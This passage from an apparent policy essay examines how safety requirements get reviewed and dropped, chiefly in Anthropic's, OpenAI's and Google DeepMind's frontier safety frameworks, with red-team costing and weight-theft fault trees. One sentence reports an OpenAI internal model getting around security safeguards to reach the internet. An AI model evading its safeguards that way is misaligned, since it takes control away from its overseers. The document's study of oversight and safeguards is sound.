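3. How many attacks get through in a test when the measure is off and the testers know it?
4. What would still protect people if this measure and all similar ones failed?
5. Which results would lead the reviewers to keep the rule, and which to drop it? They would write this down before seeing the evidence.

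Asking the third question in the shoe case would have put the undercover tests before the decision. It also helps with aircraft, because engineers can simulate an impact on a reactor with and without the protective features. Nobody can test how many cancers ALARA prevents, but the NRC could apply the change at a few sites first and measure whether doses rise, which would take a year or two instead of decades.

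The law would also need a default for late reviews. For example, the rule could continue for one more year while the agency publicly explains the delay. Any decision to relax a rule should have its own review date, so that somebody has to check whether the remaining protection is working as expected.

Such reviews would be expensive. In the earlier red-team exercise, removing the account monitoring raised break-ins from 4 to 10 in 1,000 attempts. Confirming a difference of that size takes about 3,000 attempts with the monitoring and 3,000 without it. If each attempt takes 30 hours and testers cost $100 an hour, the test would cost about $18 million. By the earlier break-even calculation, the monitoring is worth $180 million a year, so testing it every five years would cost about 2% of what it is worth over that period.

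Repeating the full test for every new model would be much harder to justify, because at four models a year it would cost $72 million, or 40% of the monitoring's value. Reviewers could use automated attacks for most new models and call in human testers when a model's abilities increase sharply. For a small requirement, such as a second signature on a form, even one full test would cost more than the rule itself. The first, second and fourth questions are often cheap to answer and may be enough for such a requirement.

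Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, is the harder problem. AI companies control the models, the logs and most of the expertise needed to test a rule, and each expiry date gives them another chance to lobby. Others gain from renewal, including firms that sell compliance services and officials whose jobs depend on the rule. Stating in advance which test results will decide whether the rule is renewed limits what either side can do afterwards, but a company that helps design the test can still make it too easy or too hard.

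The reviewers therefore need to be independent of the companies and of anyone who wants a particular decision. The NRC may itself be losing some independent scrutiny. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline includes a planned rule to rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert committee that George Apostolakis chaired.

The inspector general could test the TSA's checkpoints without the department's approval, but the head of the department decided who saw a key finding. Besides making testers independent, a review law should therefore give them the right to send their results directly to the people who run the measure, and to publish at least whether it passed.

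## How AI companies have dropped their own requirements

AI companies also write safety requirements for themselves, and they can drop these without asking a legislature or regulator. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its best-known promise, to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Both the company and Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, published their reasons.

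### The original design

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version built from conditional promises. If a model reached a certain ability, the company would put certain safeguards in place. The policy groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The main thresholds are ASL-3, which covers persistent attempts at misuse and theft of the weights by anyone other than a state, and ASL-4, which would also cover theft by states.

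| If a model can | Anthropic must have |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop such weapons | ASL-4 protection, which Anthropic had yet to define in detail |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it has reduced the risk from models with bad goals to an acceptable level |
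| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case too |

If the company could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 in May 2025 for this reason.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it to the 2023 policy, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

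### What changed in 2026

| Before | After version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| No training or release of models capable of catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | A promise to delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |
| ASL-4 security at the highest thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A written safety case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation to the industry, at a higher threshold |
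| Radiological and nuclear weapons on the list of dangers, and hacking under continuing assessment | Not mentioned |
| ASL-3 protections | Kept |

Anthropic also now requires itself to publish a risk report every three to six months and to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but does not promise to meet.

Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic weakened only its commitments about future safeguards and did not lower any already in place. The nuclear procedure, by contrast, relaxes the treatment of equipment that plants already have. Nobody could test what the ASL-4 safeguards contributed by switching them off, because Anthropic had never built them.

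Four smaller revisions followed, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. In April Anthropic clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks it should. It then gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

Another change reduced scrutiny inside the company. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance saw the complete risk report. Version 3.4 requires that at least 200 employees see it, and the others get a version with a few deletions. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

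Anthropic also narrowed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, AI crosses the threshold if it seems to have doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would normally take two. If AI tools double what researchers achieve but other difficulties halve it, progress continues at its old pace and the threshold has not been crossed.

### The reasons, sorted

Anthropic has kept a log of changes since 2023 and gives a reason for most of them. The table groups the main removals by type of reason.

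| Kind of reason | What Anthropic dropped or relaxed | The argument |
|---|---|---|
| One company cannot do it alone | Security against states, and acceptable risk regardless of what rivals do (2026) | The strongest security needs government help, and if careful developers stop, careless ones set the pace |
| It distorts judgement | The promise to pause (2026) | It gives staff a reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold |
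| It is poor value | Full tests every three months, now every six (2024) | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing |
| It is poor value | Writing the next level's tests in advance (2025) | It would add needless complexity |
| The danger is small | Automatic ASL-3 for models that can copy and sustain themselves (2024) | At the level first considered, this ability does not call for ASL-3 |
| The danger is small | Protection of the weights from sophisticated insiders (2025) | Few employees could steal them |
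| A test showed that it does nothing | Nothing | |

Anthropic did not explain why it removed certain dangers from its list in 2026, so they do not fit any row of the table. Williams and Freund guess that the company no longer expects these dangers to lead to a catastrophe.

Anthropic considered it "infeasible" to meet the requirement while keeping up with its rivals. Anthropic (2026) cites RAND, a research organisation, which considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". But Anthropic could have complied with its old policy by stopping training. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the higher standards within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

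Anthropic argues that falling behind would be dangerous because the company would lose its ability to do safety research while less careful developers took the lead. By this argument, the pause would be harmful if one company did it alone, but it could still prevent disaster if every company did it. The argument depends on a prediction about competitors, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

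The complaint about distorted judgement has more direct support, though it comes from Karnofsky, an insider defending his own reform. He describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that this was increasingly hard to rule out and involved more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, it abolished the threshold. The determination drew on a staff survey in which the company followed up only the worrying answers, which is the sort of evidence such pressure would produce. But crossing that threshold would have required only a written case and security that Anthropic already had, so much less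 was at stake than at higher thresholds.

### Whether anything was dropped because it was inert

No published test showed that any of these requirements had no effect on safety. In the two cases that come closest, Anthropic judged the danger to be small when it removed the requirement, but it published an argument rather than a measurement.

The argument about insiders is that mass harm from weapons would require many people to have an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a break-in that works for any user than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights would therefore not change the risk much. A fault tree can show what this depends on. In the imaginary service, thieves make 0.2 attempts a year, access control fails to stop 5% of them, and the outbound data limit fails to stop 10%. Suppose that one attempt in twenty comes from an insider whom access control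 cannot stop. The theft risk is then

(0.19 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.002 disasters a year,

which is twice the earlier figure, although insiders make only 5% of the attempts. The total risk rises by just 7%, because misuse accounts for most of it, so on these figures Anthropic's argument holds up. If the insider also knows how to get around the data limit, the total rises by more than three quarters. The small number of insiders is therefore not enough to settle the matter. Anthropic would also need to estimate how much more often they succeed.

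The timing is also suspicious, because Anthropic excluded these insiders on 14 May 2025, the same month it declared ASL-3 in force. Karnofsky recalls that some staff had believed the standard covered sophisticated employees with authorised access, but he thinks covering them was unrealistic in the time available. If he is right, Anthropic may have excluded them partly because protecting against them was infeasible, although the only reason recorded in the log is that the danger is small.

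Anthropic also kept its requirement for biological weapons classifiers despite some evidence against it. The laboratory trial with novices could have been used to argue for dropping them, but Anthropic reasonably considered the results ambiguous. The company's decisions therefore followed cost more closely than test results, since it kept what it had already built at a reasonable cost and gave up what it expected to be ruinous.

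### What Karnofsky thinks the requirements achieved

Karnofsky's account is unusual because he judges individual requirements by their effects inside the company. He considers the classifiers a partial success. Researchers prioritized them largely because the policy required resistance to break-ins, and he is confident that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without that requirement.

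Much of the work was coordination between departments with other priorities. They had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions, and make sure that partners selling the models also ran the classifiers. A public requirement gave the departments a common goal, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

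There is no comparison company for checking whether the policy led Anthropic to build its classifiers. Anthropic notes that some other developers have also introduced classifiers against biological weapons. They may have been following Anthropic's example, in which case the policy achieved even more than Karnofsky credits it with. But they may have had their own reasons, which would suggest that Anthropic might have built classifiers without the policy too.

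He calls the limits on outbound data a pretty good bet, but one that people could reasonably dispute. He also thinks that without these limits, Anthropic would probably still have met the narrower version of ASL-3 security, which excludes sophisticated insiders. But a measure can reduce risk even if it isn't needed to meet a standard, as the data limit does in the imaginary service.

His larger worry is that the policy led Anthropic to concentrate too much on protecting the weights and to neglect many small, dull improvements that would help against a wider range of attacks. A later incident fits this concern. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic that contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, and the route had stayed open for several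 weeks. They did not need to copy any weights, so a limit on outbound data would not have stopped them.

Karnofsky also helped write Anthropic's May 2025 report explaining why it believed its safeguards met ASL-3. Gathering the information in one place gave staff a much better idea of where the biggest weaknesses were and which parts of the case it depended on most. Later, when somebody proposed an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the report's next update. This made staff reluctant to weaken safeguards, although they were still allowed to.

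### Promises that restrain a company later

Critics of the rewrite argue that a promise to pause is valuable because it might stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that investors and customers want. While the company's models are safe enough, the promise has no observable effect. No current test can show whether it would stop a release, because the company has not yet faced that temptation (a "demand", in the terms used earlier).

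Williams and Freund share part of this worry. They think that breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action, and that admitting to a high risk in a published report will not provoke the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. But they had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and on balance they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep.

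Karnofsky replies that the old promise worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew the leadership had set a public goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. The threat of a pause added little, he says, and the roadmap can have the same effect with achievable goals. He also thinks specifying in advance when a pause would do good is very hard. A company that paused while the evidence was still ambiguous might simply look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

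The two sides disagree about two quantities. If a dangerous model arrives,

chance that the company stops = chance that it recognises the danger × chance that it stops once it has.

Nobody has measured these chances or how a promise changes them, but suppose that without a promise the chance of recognition is 80% and the chance of then stopping is 30%, so the company stops 24% of the time. If a promise raises the chance of stopping after recognition to 60%, it does good as long as the pressure it creates does not push the chance of recognition below 40%. But if Karnofsky is right that such promises hardly bind anyone, the chance of stopping after recognition might rise only to 33%. The promise would then do harm if the chance of recognition fell below 73%.

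The events of November 2026 provide a little evidence on both. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, though it called this judgement uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Version 2.2 of its policy would have required at least ASL-4 security at the nearest equivalent threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic's own plan at this point consists mainly of security research, complete records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, better red-teaming and risk reports.

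This admission fits Karnofsky's prediction that admitting to such things would be easier once the penalty was gone. But a company selling shares has a legal duty to disclose important risks, so it might have made the same statement under the old policy.

On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down anyway, putting off the main training of its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training any model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained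 access to the internet.

So companies do sometimes hold back without a binding promise, even when it costs them commercially. This weakens the critics' case only slightly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development but still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic also chose when its delay would begin and will choose when it ends. Under the old promise, the delay would have lasted until the safeguards met a standard.

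### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. To be tracked, a danger now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as rules for how its models behave, limits on their use in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

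This reason is about which document should cover a danger, and it does not show that the old requirement did nothing. The measurability test can also exclude a serious danger because nobody knows how to measure it, a weakness that Doorn and Hansson saw in nuclear risk analysis.

OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception has more conditions than Anthropic's old one. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

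Google DeepMind made its protections conditional in February 2025, a year before Anthropic. In its revised Frontier Safety Framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. It said they would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in its safety framework. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold to its own framework for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. The two companies had access to much the same public research, so they probably disagree about what a safety framework is for.

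### What to publish when a requirement goes

Anthropic already publishes more than the minimum. It marks the differences between most versions of its policy, and its risk reports include a section on changes since the previous report. It also keeps an archive of old roadmap goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original wording of one such goal, its target date, how confident the company had been of meeting it, and why the company removed it. The goal was to build a way of finding break-ins that did at least as well as all the bounty programme's participants combined, and Anthropic removed it in October 2026 after meeting it.

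thezvi had doubted that Anthropic's risk reports would be worth much, but changed his mind after the August 2026 report included a good deal of alarming information that the company could have withheld. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out.

Outsiders cannot judge from a log of changes alone whether removing a requirement was safe, because each kind of reason for removal needs different evidence. A company that calls a requirement infeasible should publish what it tried and how long it would have had to delay to comply. If it believes that a requirement distorts judgement, it should give examples of the decisions affected. If it claims that a measure is not worth its cost, it should give figures for the cost and for the risk added by dropping it. If it claims that a measure has no effect, it should test what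 happens with the measure switched off.

If the imaginary service decided to drop vetting, which now costs $150 million a year, it could publish a notice like this one before the change took effect.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is going | Checks on who may open an account |
| Kind of reason | Poor value: the checks cost $150 million a year and are worth about $120 million |
| What remains on the same path | Refusal training, the classifier and account monitoring |
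| Disasters a year | 0.013 before, 0.025 after; the company's ceiling is 0.035 |
| Weakest assumption | That refusal training and the classifier fail independently; if they always fail together, the figures are 0.041 and 0.081 |
| What would bring it back | Tests in which the classifier misses more than 2.8% of attacks, which would take the risk above the ceiling |
| Who checked | An outside reviewer with access to the test results, whose comments the company publishes in full |

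The row on the weakest assumption would change this decision, although the removal looks safe from the first four rows alone. If the two measures always fail together, the service is already above its ceiling with vetting in place, so the company should measure how often they fail together before it drops anything.

Some of these entries could help an attacker by showing which defences remain and how often they fail. A company can give the exact figures to the reviewer and publish only the reviewer's judgement of them. Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to read a nearly complete risk report and comment publicly on whether the deletions were justified. But this review is compulsory only when the trust requests it, or when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. The company could require a review for every notice about a dropped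 requirement.
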